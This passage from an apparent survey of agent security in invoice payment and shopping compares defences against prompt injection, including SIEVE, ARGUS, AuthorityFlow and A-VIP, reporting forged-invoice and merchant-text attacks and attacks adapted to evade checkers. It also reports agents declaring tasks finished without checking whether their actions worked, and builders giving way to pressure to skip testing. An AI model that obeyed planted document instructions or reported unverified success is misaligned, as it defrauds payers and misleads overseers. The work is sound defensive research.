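The necessity figure is the model's estimate of whether the user's task requires this action. SIEVE approves actions that score at least 0.8, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. The risk of a money transfer is set at 1, so the last term is zero. If relevance and necessity both get the maximum score, the total is 0.8, and SIEVE approves the payment however unreliable the source is. For plain-text bills, then, SIEVE depends mainly on a model's judgement of whether the fee belongs to the task.

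The table shows results on AgentLure. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Liang and colleagues used the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request hidden to see which actions the documents alone would cause. IPIGuard restricts the agent to a graph of tool calls planned in advance.

| Defence | Clean utility, GPT-4o-mini | Attack succeeds, GPT-4o-mini | Clean utility, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack succeeds, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
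|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 28.8% | 100.0% | 33.1% |
| MELON | 65.0% | 1.6% | not tested | not tested |
| IPIGuard | not tested | not tested | 42.5% | 2.81% |
| DRIFT | 80.0% | 8.1% | 82.5% | 6.56% |
| ARGUS | 87.5% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 9.69% |
| SIEVE | not tested | not tested | 97.5% | 5.94% |

SIEVE has the best balance on DeepSeek, but its lead over ARGUS in clean utility is only three tasks, 39 to 36 out of the 40 without attacks. Stopping an attack also doesn't ensure that the agent completes the user's task. When an attack was present, agents completed only 43.8% of users' tasks with SIEVE and 39.1% with ARGUS.

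On AgentDojo, SIEVE had an attack success rate of 0.34%, compared with 11.99% for undefended DeepSeek-V3.1, and a clean utility of 87.63%, compared with 89.69%. The attack rates are averages over four ways of wording the attack, and three of those wordings hardly worked even without a defence. Against the strongest wording, SIEVE cut attack success from 41.31% to 0.84%, which is a better measure of its effect. ARGUS cut attack success on AgentDojo from 38.1% to 5.0% with GPT-4o-mini.

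Both groups also tested their defences against attackers who knew about them. For ARGUS, the attack writers saw how it had blocked each attack and rewrote the text. Overall attack success rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for attacks hidden in messages from another agent it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. For SIEVE, a language model rewrote each attack once, and the success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%. Neither test let attackers keep trying against the final system.

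A company could catch this fee, like the false bill that got past PIGuard, by checking its supplier master file and purchase orders, without relying on a model to judge it.

### When the forged invoice is the only evidence

One of the rewritten attacks on ARGUS used a forged invoice in which the attacker's account was the only one available. The user asked the agent to pay, and the agent opened the invoice and proposed a payment to that account. ARGUS traced the account number to the invoice, and the invoice to the user's request. It allowed the payment because the payment matched that request and the invoice contained no genuine account that conflicted with the attacker's.

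Liang and colleagues found that in all 19 attacks that beat SIEVE on AgentLure, the user had told the agent to follow an email, calendar event or other document, and the attacker had completely replaced its genuine content. In one, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a meeting invitation. The attacker's version told the agent to share a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE's model approved. The researchers point out that asking the user may not help, because the user may not know what the genuine invitation said.

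The buyer needs a record from another source, because reading the document better can't solve this problem, just as it couldn't for the electricity bill that ROPE refused.

Weng and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems combine ARGUS with signed records, source authentication, checks on the issuer and tests of consistency across records. A consistency test could be a three-way match, so their proposal supports using reconciliation here, but they didn't build or test any of these measures. A signature can show that the supplier issued an invoice, but not that the goods arrived.

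*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) proposes a way to decide when several records are enough to trust a value. It criticises CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems for considering where a value came from but not whether it is correct, which forces them to refuse any decisive value from an untrusted source. Its method instead accepts a value if enough independent sources corroborate it. The number of independent sources is the smallest number of controllers that an attacker would have to corrupt to affect all the evidence. An invoice, a purchase order and a goods receipt could count as three sources, but only if a different party controlled each.

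### Which source settles which fact

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) presents AuthorityFlow, a defence based on the idea that a source can be reliable for one fact but not for another. AuthorityFlow addresses attacks that keep the agent's action the same but change a value in it, such as the recipient of a payment.

AuthorityFlow first works out which source has authority over which fact for the user's task, and fixes these decisions before checking any proposed value. Claims that a document makes about its own authority don't count. When the agent proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow identifies the facts behind each value and the evidence for them. For a fact f with evidence E, the test is

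V(E, f) = S(E, f) ∧ A(E, f)

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and A is 1 if every source in the evidence has authority over that fact. AuthorityFlow blocks the call unless both are 1 for every fact behind it.

Suppose an agent must pay a supplier called Acme, and the buyer's master file has authority over account numbers. A forged invoice clearly lists the attacker's account as Acme's, so S is 1, but the invoice has no authority over that fact, so A is 0. If the agent picks another supplier's account from the master file, A is 1 but S is 0, because that entry isn't evidence about Acme. ROPE's RECORD rule would accept the other supplier's account.

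To test the system, Wang and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into FactAuthBench, a set of 144 tasks that the agent performs both with and without an attack. In one example, the attacker's text supplies a new account number while the payee's protected record stays unchanged. The table gives results for two models.

| Defence | Clean utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack succeeds, Qwen3.6-27B | Clean utility, GPT-4o | Attack succeeds, GPT-4o |
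|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 79.17% | 79.17% | 43.06% |
| DRIFT | 86.11% | 39.58% | 79.86% | 37.50% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |

The 93.06% is striking because a correct record existed and the agent still used the attacker's value. A master file is therefore not enough if the agent can ignore it. MELON, which had the lowest attack success rate in Weng and colleagues' tests, gave Qwen little protection here. CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, but with it the agent completed fewer than half of the legitimate tasks.

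Both parts of the test help block attacks. Removing the check on authority raised attack success on Qwen from 9.03% to 62.50%, and removing the check on support raised it to 28.47%. Giving each source a fixed level of trust, regardless of the task, made little difference to attacks but cut clean utility to 59.72%.

A company that uses a supplier master file also decides which source has authority, but it decides once for all payments, and ordinary code can apply that decision exactly. AuthorityFlow instead has a language model judge the evidence, so its results depend on which model is used. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, attack success was 24.31% and clean utility was 62.50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifying model still needs to be more robust to adversarial reasoning.

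AuthorityFlow's flexibility suits a general assistant whose tasks change between requests, but paying suppliers is repetitive enough that a fixed rule seems better. The tests of both AuthorityFlow and ROPE assume that attackers can't alter protected records.

The defences compare as follows.

| Defence | What it treats as trusted | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request, and values whose recorded origin satisfies the tool's rules | Code |
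| FIDES | Data with no untrusted source | Code, using labels set by developers |
| SIEVE | The user's request, and output fields that the plan names in advance | Code where possible, otherwise mostly a model |
| ARGUS | The user's request, and passages that fit it and what the agent read before | Models |
| AuthorityFlow | A source with authority over the particular fact | A model, within limits fixed before the check |

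The systems that rely on code alone stop nearly every attack in their tests but also refuse many legitimate tasks. Those that use a model's judgment complete more tasks but let more attacks through. A buyer with good records can avoid some of this trade-off, because code can look up the trusted value in them.

### Signed purchases and the choices behind them

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records, one of the measures that Weng and colleagues recommend. It sets rules for agents that shop on a person's behalf, and each purchase carries three signed authorisations, or mandates. The intent mandate records what the user wants, the cart mandate lists the goods and prices, and the payment mandate authorises the charge. Any change to a mandate after signing can be detected.

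In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent they had built with Gemini 2.5 Flash to follow the protocol. The user always asked for basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to rank that product first, the agent did so in all 10 trials. In another 10 trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. The signatures remained valid throughout because the attacks changed the agent's decisions before anyone signed, and the signatures don't protect that stage. The test was small and covered only one task.

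Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger study in September on Google's own sample code. They assumed an honest user and a merchant who writes misleading product descriptions. The attacks had three different aims:

- to make the agent fetch another customer's payment details, which succeeded in 90% of 50 trials
- to put something in the cart that didn't match the listing, such as a higher price or an extra item, which succeeded in 56% of 50 trials
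- to persuade the agent to choose a more expensive product, which succeeded in 73.3% of 90 trials

The last result comes from a newer version of the model than the other two. The researchers had also improved the attacks' wording over several rounds against the undefended agent, so a merchant's first attempt might succeed less often. In the first round, the attack on payment details succeeded only 32% of the time.

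In the attack on the agent's choice, the merchant's text makes a false claim, for instance that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one, but contains no instruction. The attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 41.1% on GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all 12 trials when it read the same text on a web page.

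Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, mainly compares records. To protect payment details, it gives the agent a single-use token tied to the user's session, so the agent can't name another customer's account. To protect the cart, it keeps a snapshot of the listing that the merchant displayed and checks that

- every product, unit price and currency in the cart matches the snapshot
- no quantity exceeds what the user requested
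- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product

These conditions resemble those of an invoice match, and ordinary code can check them. The binding checks stopped every type of forged cart in the tests without rejecting any legitimate one. A-VIP also has a text scanner, but attackers who could see its results and retry got 79% of their cart-altering instructions past it.

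However, the merchant wrote the listing in the snapshot. Comparing the cart with the snapshot catches a price that changes after the user sees it, but not a listing that was misleading from the start.

AP2 also has optional limits that the sample agent in the main tests leaves empty. Louck and colleagues applied two of them to carts from successful attacks on 27 models. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 carts that sent money to the attacker, and a price ceiling set at the requested price rejected all 534 carts with inflated prices. The ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item because the total hadn't changed, but A-VIP catches these by comparing individual lines. The payee list works like a supplier master file, the ceiling like the price on a purchase order, and the line comparison like a line-by-line match. This is unusually direct evidence that such checks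 complement each other, though the researchers tested the two limits on finished carts, not on a live agent with attackers trying to get around them.

None of the binding checks stopped the agent from choosing the more expensive product. The researchers ran them on 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind, and all 68 passed because each contained a genuine product at its displayed price. Invoice matching has the same weakness. If a supplier's false claim persuades an agent to order the more expensive of two parts, the mistake is in the purchase order, and the invoice will match it.

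For these cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. It flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product where the user hadn't stated a budget, but none of the 8 where they had. The confirmation step protects only users who read the message before approving, and it isn't triggered if the merchant's product costs no more than the cheapest alternative.

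## Tests of agents that do the matching themselves

ROPE checks account numbers without a language model, but some products, such as Microsoft's planned matching agent, use one for part of the check. Text on the invoice can then influence the check as well as the payment. Researchers have tested how well agents match and review ordinary invoices, but have not yet tested them on invoices written to deceive the agents.

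### Six invoices and a corrected receipt

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, gave fifteen models a small three-way match. Each agent had to compare six supplier invoices line by line with the purchase orders and goods receipts. It passed only if it posted exactly the invoices that matched and reported exactly the right discrepancies. All fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, in compressed versions that fit on a single computer. They are probably weaker than the best models a company could buy.

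Ten of the fifteen passed. Of the five that failed, three completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks, so we can learn little about invoices in particular from their failures. One of them, Nemotron 3 Nano, failed mostly because it wrote its tool calls in a format the software couldn't read.

The researchers then ran the task again with a change partway through. When the agent first opened one of the goods receipts, it received a notice that the receipt had been corrected because the buyer had rejected some units. One invoice that had matched now billed for more units than the buyer had accepted. Four of the fifteen models passed this version, all of them among the ten that had passed the original. The notice alerted the agents to the correction, but in most of the benchmark's tasks they had to reopen the record to see the new figures.

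Each model attempted each version only once, so chance may explain some of the failures. An agent also failed if it posted the right invoices but left a discrepancy out of its report, so six failures don't necessarily mean six overpayments. Still, the task shows how an agent can have access to a current record and keep using an old one. Code that reads the receipt immediately before payment would use the corrected figure without having to detect the change.

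The table shows how many tasks each model completed across the whole benchmark, which also covers travel, software and office work. Corrections lowered most models' overall scores too. The six models not listed completed at most four tasks in either version.

| Model | Completed with final information from the start (of 24) | Completed with a correction partway (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 20 |
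| Qwen3.6 27B (coding version) | 22 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17 | 14 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 17 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8 | 4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7 | 6 |

Zhu and colleagues grade the invoice task with ordinary code, which works out the correct match from the original data. A short program could therefore do the comparison that five of the models failed, at least when the invoices and records are already split into fields. Real invoices often aren't split this way, so a model may still have to read them first.

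Another version of the task tested what agents do when they can't tell whether an action has worked. The first time the agent posted invoices, the software replied only that it had submitted them. The posting had gone through in one run but not in another, and the agent could check the ledger to find out. Across the twelve tasks with such a test, agents received an unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235 of these runs they neither successfully checked the result nor repeated the action, and in 214 of those 235 they then submitted their work as finished.

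Agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs when the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In accounts payable, an agent could tell a clerk that an invoice is in the books when it isn't, or enter the same invoice twice by repeating the posting without checking. The buyer's payment record is a defence against duplicate invoices, so it shouldn't depend on an agent's assessment of whether its last action worked.

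### When the agent writes the purchase order

A purchasing agent can also introduce errors into the record that a later invoice will be matched against. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, agents compared six quotes for office chairs and ordered from the cheapest supplier that met the buyer's conditions. Ten of the fifteen models succeeded. When a correction raised the number of chairs from 36 to 44, which made a different quote the cheapest, seven of the ten failed. In seven of the runs with a correction, the agent ordered the old quantity.

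*Anchor* (2026) describes a strange mistake in a simulated purchasing task. The agent worked out that the company should accept only one customer order and that the stock on hand seemed to cover it. It then considered whether to create a purchase order for a quantity of zero, and created an order anyway. It should have confirmed the customer's order and stopped.

Neither case involved an attacker, but a planted instruction could also get an agent to place an order nobody needed, and the supplier's invoice would then match the order. This is another reason to have someone other than the agent authorise purchases.

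### An invoice reviewer built by another model

Companies may also ask a model to build their invoice-checking agent for them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this kind of work. In the invoice task, the model had to build an agent that reviews supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flags the invoices a person should stop. The instructions left out the rule for deciding what to flag, and the sample data left out several types of fault. The model had to learn the rule by questioning a simulated business user.

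The researchers then ran the finished agent on 60 invoices that the builder hadn't seen. The score depended on several things:

- whether the agent made the right decision to flag or not (30%)
- how many of the faulty invoices it caught (30%)
- whether it named the right type of fault (20%)
- whether its explanation was specific enough for a reviewer to act on, as judged by a language model (20%)

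Each model built three agents separately. The benchmark's main measure takes the lowest of the three scores on each invoice and averages those lowest scores over all 60 invoices, so a model scores well only if all three of its agents do. The models worked either in the researchers' own software, AppSci-Agent, or in a commercial coding tool. In some runs, the researchers also told them to write their own tests and use them to improve the agent.

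| Model | Building software | Score without own tests | Score with own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | AppSci-Agent | 97.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 55.2% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AppSci-Agent | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 13.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | AppSci-Agent | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 81.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | AppSci-Agent | 19.0% | 15.0% |
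| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AppSci-Agent | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AppSci-Agent | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AppSci-Agent | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores vary so much because one bad agent out of three lowers the result sharply. With Opus 5, two of the three agents built in AppSci-Agent with tests gave answers in the wrong format. Opus 4.8's agents averaged 72% in the same setting, but scored only 25% on the lowest-of-three measure. The task isn't especially hard. Two people who built invoice reviewers with help from Claude Code each scored 99%. In a separate check, a model judged that the correct answer followed from the written policy for 59 of the 60 invoices.

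The builders' own tests were a poor guide to the agents' quality. In one case, Opus 4.8 revised its invoice reviewer and the agent's score on those tests rose by 54.9 points, but its score on the 60 unseen invoices didn't change.

Even the 97.0% result is little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack, because it is an average over invoices that nobody wrote to fool this particular agent. A fraudster can keep revising an invoice until it passes. Srivastava and colleagues list resistance to planted instructions as a safeguard for agents that summarise calls or make slides, but not for the invoice reviewer. Zhu and colleagues explain that good results on their benchmark are no evidence of how an agent would perform against attackers.

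Srivastava and colleagues tested how builders respond to a business user who pushes them to cut corners. In the invoice task, the user applied five kinds of pressure. The builder resisted two and gave way to two, and the fifth came too late in the conversation to judge its response. Across all the tasks, builders gave way all six times that the user dismissed the need for testing. Giving way on testing matters for security because an invoice checker may go into use untested, but it is a different problem from an instruction hidden in an invoice.

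### A match that passed and a warning the agent ignored

An agent can match documents correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the match. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) presents a system that uses records of an agent's past work to find the causes of its mistakes. In the paper's invoice example, the agent declares the three-way match satisfied but ignores a flag in the supplier's record that calls for a procurement review.

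The case appears to be constructed. Zhao and colleagues at Amazon developed their system on a company's own agent but couldn't publish its confidential data, so they tested the system on 75 synthetic records, 60 of which contained a failure. The example therefore illustrates a possible mistake but doesn't show how often real agents make it.

The mistake is plausible because the match compares only quantities and prices, so the invoice can pass while the supplier is still flagged for review. The agent treated a pass as permission to go ahead. Ordinary code could prevent this by releasing a payment only when the match succeeds and the supplier's record has no open flags.

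Such mistakes may be harder to find afterwards when fraud is involved. TRACE looks for signs that a user was dissatisfied, such as a correction or a repeated question. If an agent approves a fraudulent invoice and tells the clerk that everything matched, the clerk has no reason to complain, and the first complaint may come from the real supplier, who hasn't been paid.

### Why a second model may miss the same fault

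A company worried about these errors might have a second agent check the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, explain why this can help less than it seems to. Suppose each checker misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. For two events that each have probability p, the correlation is

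r = (probability of both − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this gives the chance that both checkers miss the fault:

probability of both = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. The second checker would catch 90% of the faults that the first one missed if the misses were independent, but only 45% with that correlation.

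The agents' errors are probably somewhat correlated, because two agents built on the same model are likely to misread the same text, and an instruction that deceives one will tend to deceive the other. The same problem appeared before language models, in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. In that experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict.

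Using models from different companies reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine language models from seven families judged pieces of generated text, and together they were worth about two independent judges. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When nine judges are worth two independent ones, r is about 0.44. This is only a rough guide to what r might be in accounts payable, because judging text differs from checking invoices.

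The benefit of a third or fourth checker is also hard to predict, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a larger group will all miss the same fault. With p at 10% and r at about 0.44, nine checkers would all miss a fault 4.6% of the time if there are some faults that every model misses. If faults vary smoothly in difficulty, the figure could be as low as 0.9%.

These formulas describe faults that occur by chance, but an attacker chooses the fault. An attacker who can buy access to the model the buyer uses could try different texts and send only one that works. For that text, p may be close to 1, and a second copy of the model would add almost no protection.

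### The duplicate invoice and the suppressed exception

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading a check on three things: who controls the checker, how many technical components it shares with the system it checks, and who could have altered the evidence. Each gets a score from 0 to 3, and the lowest score is the overall grade. They apply this method to an imagined agent that does three-way matching, flags exceptions and drafts findings.

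Two of the faults they consider are particularly relevant: a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, and an instruction planted in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress an exception. The table shows the probability, in their model, that an audit finds and reports each fault after the agent has missed it.

| Who checks the agent | Overall grade | Duplicate invoice, altered payee | Instruction that suppresses an exception |
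|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An internal team, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| An outside firm, using another company's model, a rule-based match and tamper-evident records | 2 | 90.0% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, as they make clear, and not from measurements of a deployed agent. The 5.9%, for example, is the product of an assumed 60% chance that the internal team reports what its agent finds and a 9.9% chance that the agent finds it. The 9.9% in turn depends on how much the two agents' errors are assumed to overlap. Other reasonable choices give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms, so a company can't use it to estimate how many honest invoices each arrangement would delay.

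The difference between the two faults is more useful than the exact figures. The rule-based match detects the duplicate invoice every time, and its figure is 90% only because the calculation assumes the outside firm reports 90% of what it finds. The rules don't detect the planted instruction, so finding it depends on the other model. If the outside firm's checks are no more independent on this fault than models from different vendors usually are, the figure for the planted instruction falls from 77.3% to 45.8%, while the figure for the duplicate stays at 90%.

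The rules can decide the case of the duplicate invoice only if they also cover the payee's account and earlier payments, which an ordinary three-way match doesn't. But Ghanem and Al-Bander may be too pessimistic about the planted instruction. If the instruction made the agent hide a price or quantity mismatch, code that reran the match from the original records would still find it. The rules would miss only an exception that depended on judgement, such as a suspicious explanation for a change of address. If code also placed the hold and the agent couldn't release it, the invoice would stay on hold after a failed match despite the instruction.

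Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that even a rule-based checker is affected by any fault in the connection through which it and the agent read their data. They describe a register of 3,413 web addresses kept by a company that provides verification services. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content, and in 74 of these cases the reading stopped exactly at the software's size limit. The records were incomplete, although nobody had tampered with them. If software cut off the last page of a long invoice in the same way, a correct comparison of the remaining lines could pass an invoice that should have failed.

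## Matching in real companies: event logs, audits and surveys

The agents in these tests checked invented invoices for invented companies. Real companies have matched invoices for decades, and their accounting software keeps an event log of each step in a purchase, when it happened, and which person or program did it. In process mining, analysts use this log to reconstruct purchases and look for payments that skipped a required step. Their studies give some idea of how consistently companies apply the match when nobody is attacking it.

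### A quarter of a million order lines

In 2019, a multinational paint company operating from the Netherlands released a log of its purchasing for a research competition. According to the official description, *BPI Challenge 2019*, the log covers 251,734 order lines (single items on purchase orders) and 1,595,923 steps taken by 607 people and 20 automated programs.

The company uses two versions of the three-way match. In the common version, staff may enter an invoice before the goods arrive, but the software blocks payment until somebody records the receipt. In the stricter version, they may enter the invoice only after the receipt. Two-way matching needs no receipt. The company handles invoices for consignment goods in a separate process and doesn't match them to the order line.

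The line counts in the table come from *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling* (Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues, 2019). The other figures come from *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether each completed purchase had followed the required order of steps.

| Type of match | Order lines | Share of lines | Median value | Completed lines that followed the steps |
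|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way, invoice may come first | 221,010 | 87.8% | €594 | 96.8% |
| Three-way, goods must come first | 15,182 | 6.0% | €402 | 80.5% |
| Two-way | 1,044 | 0.4% | €6,174 | 100% |
| Consignment, no invoice match | 14,498 | 5.8% | €0 | 100% |

The company rescaled all the amounts before releasing them, so the euro values aren't real, but they keep their original ratios. The median two-way line is worth about ten times as much as a typical three-way line, so the share of money the company pays without a goods receipt is probably well above 0.4%. The perfect score for two-way matching means little, because it covers only 289 completed lines and the test required only an order, then an invoice, then a payment.

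The scores for the two three-way groups imply that about 7,400 of 183,000 completed lines, or 4%, departed from the required steps. In the same log, Gutermuth and colleagues found 1,704 sequences in which staff had entered or paid an invoice before the goods arrived, although the rule for that line required the goods first. Separately, they found 1,406 lines that fitted none of their models of normal purchasing. The totals differ because each test defines a deviation differently, and none of them is a count of fraud.

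The payment block matters most when the invoice arrives before the goods, which happened in about 9% of completed lines in the largest group. In roughly 95% of those cases, the log records that a user or program lifted the block, as required. The rest, perhaps 800 lines, have no such record. It is unclear from the log whether somebody bypassed the block or the software failed to set or record it.

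Blocks also affect honest suppliers. Even when the goods had arrived on time and no block was necessary, 21% of lines still had a block removed. These lines took a median of 91 days from order to payment, compared with 72 days for lines without a block removal, according to Porter and colleagues. Lines where the invoice came first and the block was then removed took a median of 73 days. Waiting for a receipt therefore seems to have added little delay, while the long delays came with blocks that had some other cause, possibly a disputed price or quantity.

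### Services and purchases without a receipt

Warehouse staff can't count a month of cleaning or legal advice the way they can count 100 parts. In the paint company's log, only 43.7% of completed service lines followed the required steps, compared with 93.8% of the other lines under the stricter three-way match.

Amounts also disagreed more often for services. Porter and colleagues found at least one value that didn't match the original order in 53% of service lines, compared with 1.1% of all completed lines. Services made up about 1.3% of completed lines, so by these figures they accounted for around three-fifths of the lines with a mismatch.

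Most of these mismatches are probably not overcharges. The recorded value was often close to a multiple of the expected one, which could happen if staff entered a unit price in one place and a total in another. Tax, delivery charges or rounding could explain the remaining difference. The log has no quantities, so the analysts couldn't confirm which lines were wrong. Long-running orders are also harder to compare. In the official description's example, a year's rent has one order line, twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the total. A logistics order can have hundreds of receipts. In such cases a buyer has to compare running totals, because a single instalment can look wrong even when the total is correct.

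The service receipts pose a more serious security problem. The median time between creating a service order, recording the work and recording the receipt was zero, and Porter and colleagues suspect that the company had automated a step it shouldn't have. A receipt that software creates along with the order isn't evidence that anybody did the work, but an invoice can still match it perfectly.

Many purchases have no goods receipt. In *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, Jans, Lybaert and colleagues studied orders at a large European financial institution that had led to invoices in 2007. They drew a random sample of 10,000 order lines from 402,108. The most common path, which 30.7% of the lines followed, went from order to signature, release, invoice and payment, with no goods receipt. The sample contained only 5,235 goods receipts, so at least 47% of the lines had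 none.

This was mostly normal practice. The institution allowed staff to turn off the receipt requirement in some circumstances, and its experts said that the most common paths followed its procedures. A company can therefore follow its rules and still have no record of delivery for nearly half of what it buys. A bank buys more services than a paint manufacturer, so the two logs don't really conflict. An attacker who can choose what a false invoice bills for is safer billing for a service.

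### How staff get around the match

Employees also weaken the match to save time. Berti, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing interconnected processes*, examined purchasing at ECE Group, which manages about 200 shopping centres. They found a "non-negligible" number of purchases in which staff had ordered directly from the supplier, skipped the approval steps and created the purchase order only after the invoice arrived. They give no count, so the Carnegie Mellon audit, which put such orders at 15.8% in three business units, is a better guide to how common the habit can become.

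ECE's staff had also changed purchase requisitions, the internal requests that come before an order, after managers had approved them. The changes made the requisition agree with the order. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024) describes the same practice more harshly, as a deliberate way to show managers a lower amount. Either way, the documents end up agreeing, so a later match would show nothing wrong.

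Some orders at ECE had duplicate invoices, which the company often traced to employees who had found a quicker way to enter invoices. Other orders with dozens of invoices turned out to be maintenance contracts, such as weekly cleaning. But *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* also reports orders other than maintenance contracts that a company had invoiced and paid several times. Software that checks for duplicates has to distinguish these orders from contracts billed every week.

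Workload may explain part of this behaviour. At ECE, the number of open documents correlated strongly with processing time (0.89), and changes to amounts on orders and invoices were also associated with long delays. An employee with a queue of overdue invoices has a reason to take shortcuts, and stricter matching could lengthen the queue by creating more exceptions. ECE responded to the late orders with new instructions and training, which busy staff can ignore more easily than a rule in the software.

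In the paint company's log, one supplier with 555 order lines often had a normal first payment. More than 120 days later, somebody cancelled the invoice entry, recorded a new one and cleared it for payment, all within minutes. Porter and colleagues suspect a harmless correction to a price or quantity, but the system recorded no reason, and they note that the repeat payment doesn't seem to follow a robust process. An agent with permission to cancel and re-enter invoices could follow the same steps on an attacker's instructions and leave a similar log.

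### What auditors found when they checked every payment

Auditors traditionally test a sample of transactions, whereas process mining can cover all of them. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, applied it to purchasing data from a leading global bank. They found payments that had gone through without approval, breaches of separation of duties and violations of the bank's own procedures. The bank's internal auditors had missed these when they examined the same data by conventional methods.

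Event logs are well suited to finding one person who acted in two roles. Porter and colleagues found employees at the paint company who performed more than one of the essential cross-checks. Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of Event Logs*, found staff with several potential control violations each. But a person can hold two roles legitimately. In the financial institution's sample, one employee had signed 1,512 orders and released 1,733. This would break the rule only if the employee had signed and released the same order. Collusion is harder to find, because two people who conspire leave the same log entries as two people who check each other's work.

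Automated searches for broken rules also produce many false alarms. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) describes a program that learned typical rules, such as that the finance department should issue payments, from 1,500 models of business processes. The researchers altered simulated logs and tested whether the program detected the resulting violations. With the best settings, it found 81% of them on average, but only half of its warnings were correct. It did better on processes that most organisations run in similar ways, which should include paying invoices.

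Public bodies have the same difficulties with data. Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, describe an audit by the City of Vienna that used process mining. They could answer two of their questions only in part, because data were missing and they had to simplify a complicated process. They also reworked their questions several times as they learned what data they could get.

The paint company's log has gaps that matter even more here. The company removed the approval steps before publishing it, so nobody can use it to measure how often managers overrode a failed match. The published fields don't include tolerances, so an overcharge within the limit would look like an ordinary purchase. They also leave out suppliers' bank accounts, so the payment for any line that followed every step could have gone to a thief.

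Gutermuth and colleagues trained a model to recognise their 1,406 unusual lines, and it classified lines with 99.5% accuracy. The labels came from their earlier tests, not from confirmed frauds, so this result shows only that the model learned to reproduce the results of those tests. In the full log, a program that labelled every line normal would have been 99.4% accurate.

### Calling the supplier back

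Companies usually check a supplier's new or changed bank account with a call-back. An employee finds the supplier's phone number in the company's own records, calls a known contact and asks them to confirm the account. The employee must not use a number from the invoice or from the message requesting the change.

This rule matters more now that fraud is easier to automate. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* describes criminals who use AI to create a fake supplier with tax forms, a website, contact numbers and voice agents that answer the phone. An employee who called a number on such an invoice would reach the attacker's software. The guide recommends verifying suspicious requests through a separate channel. It also recommends keeping the supplier master file small and checking it for suppliers that share a bank account.

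Asking the sender for more evidence is no substitute for checking trusted records, because the sender can invent that evidence too. In *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, the fraud lawyer Arun Chauhan considers an accounts team that questions an invoice because it has no record of the work. He says that within ten minutes a criminal can use AI to produce a convincing email thread agreeing the price.

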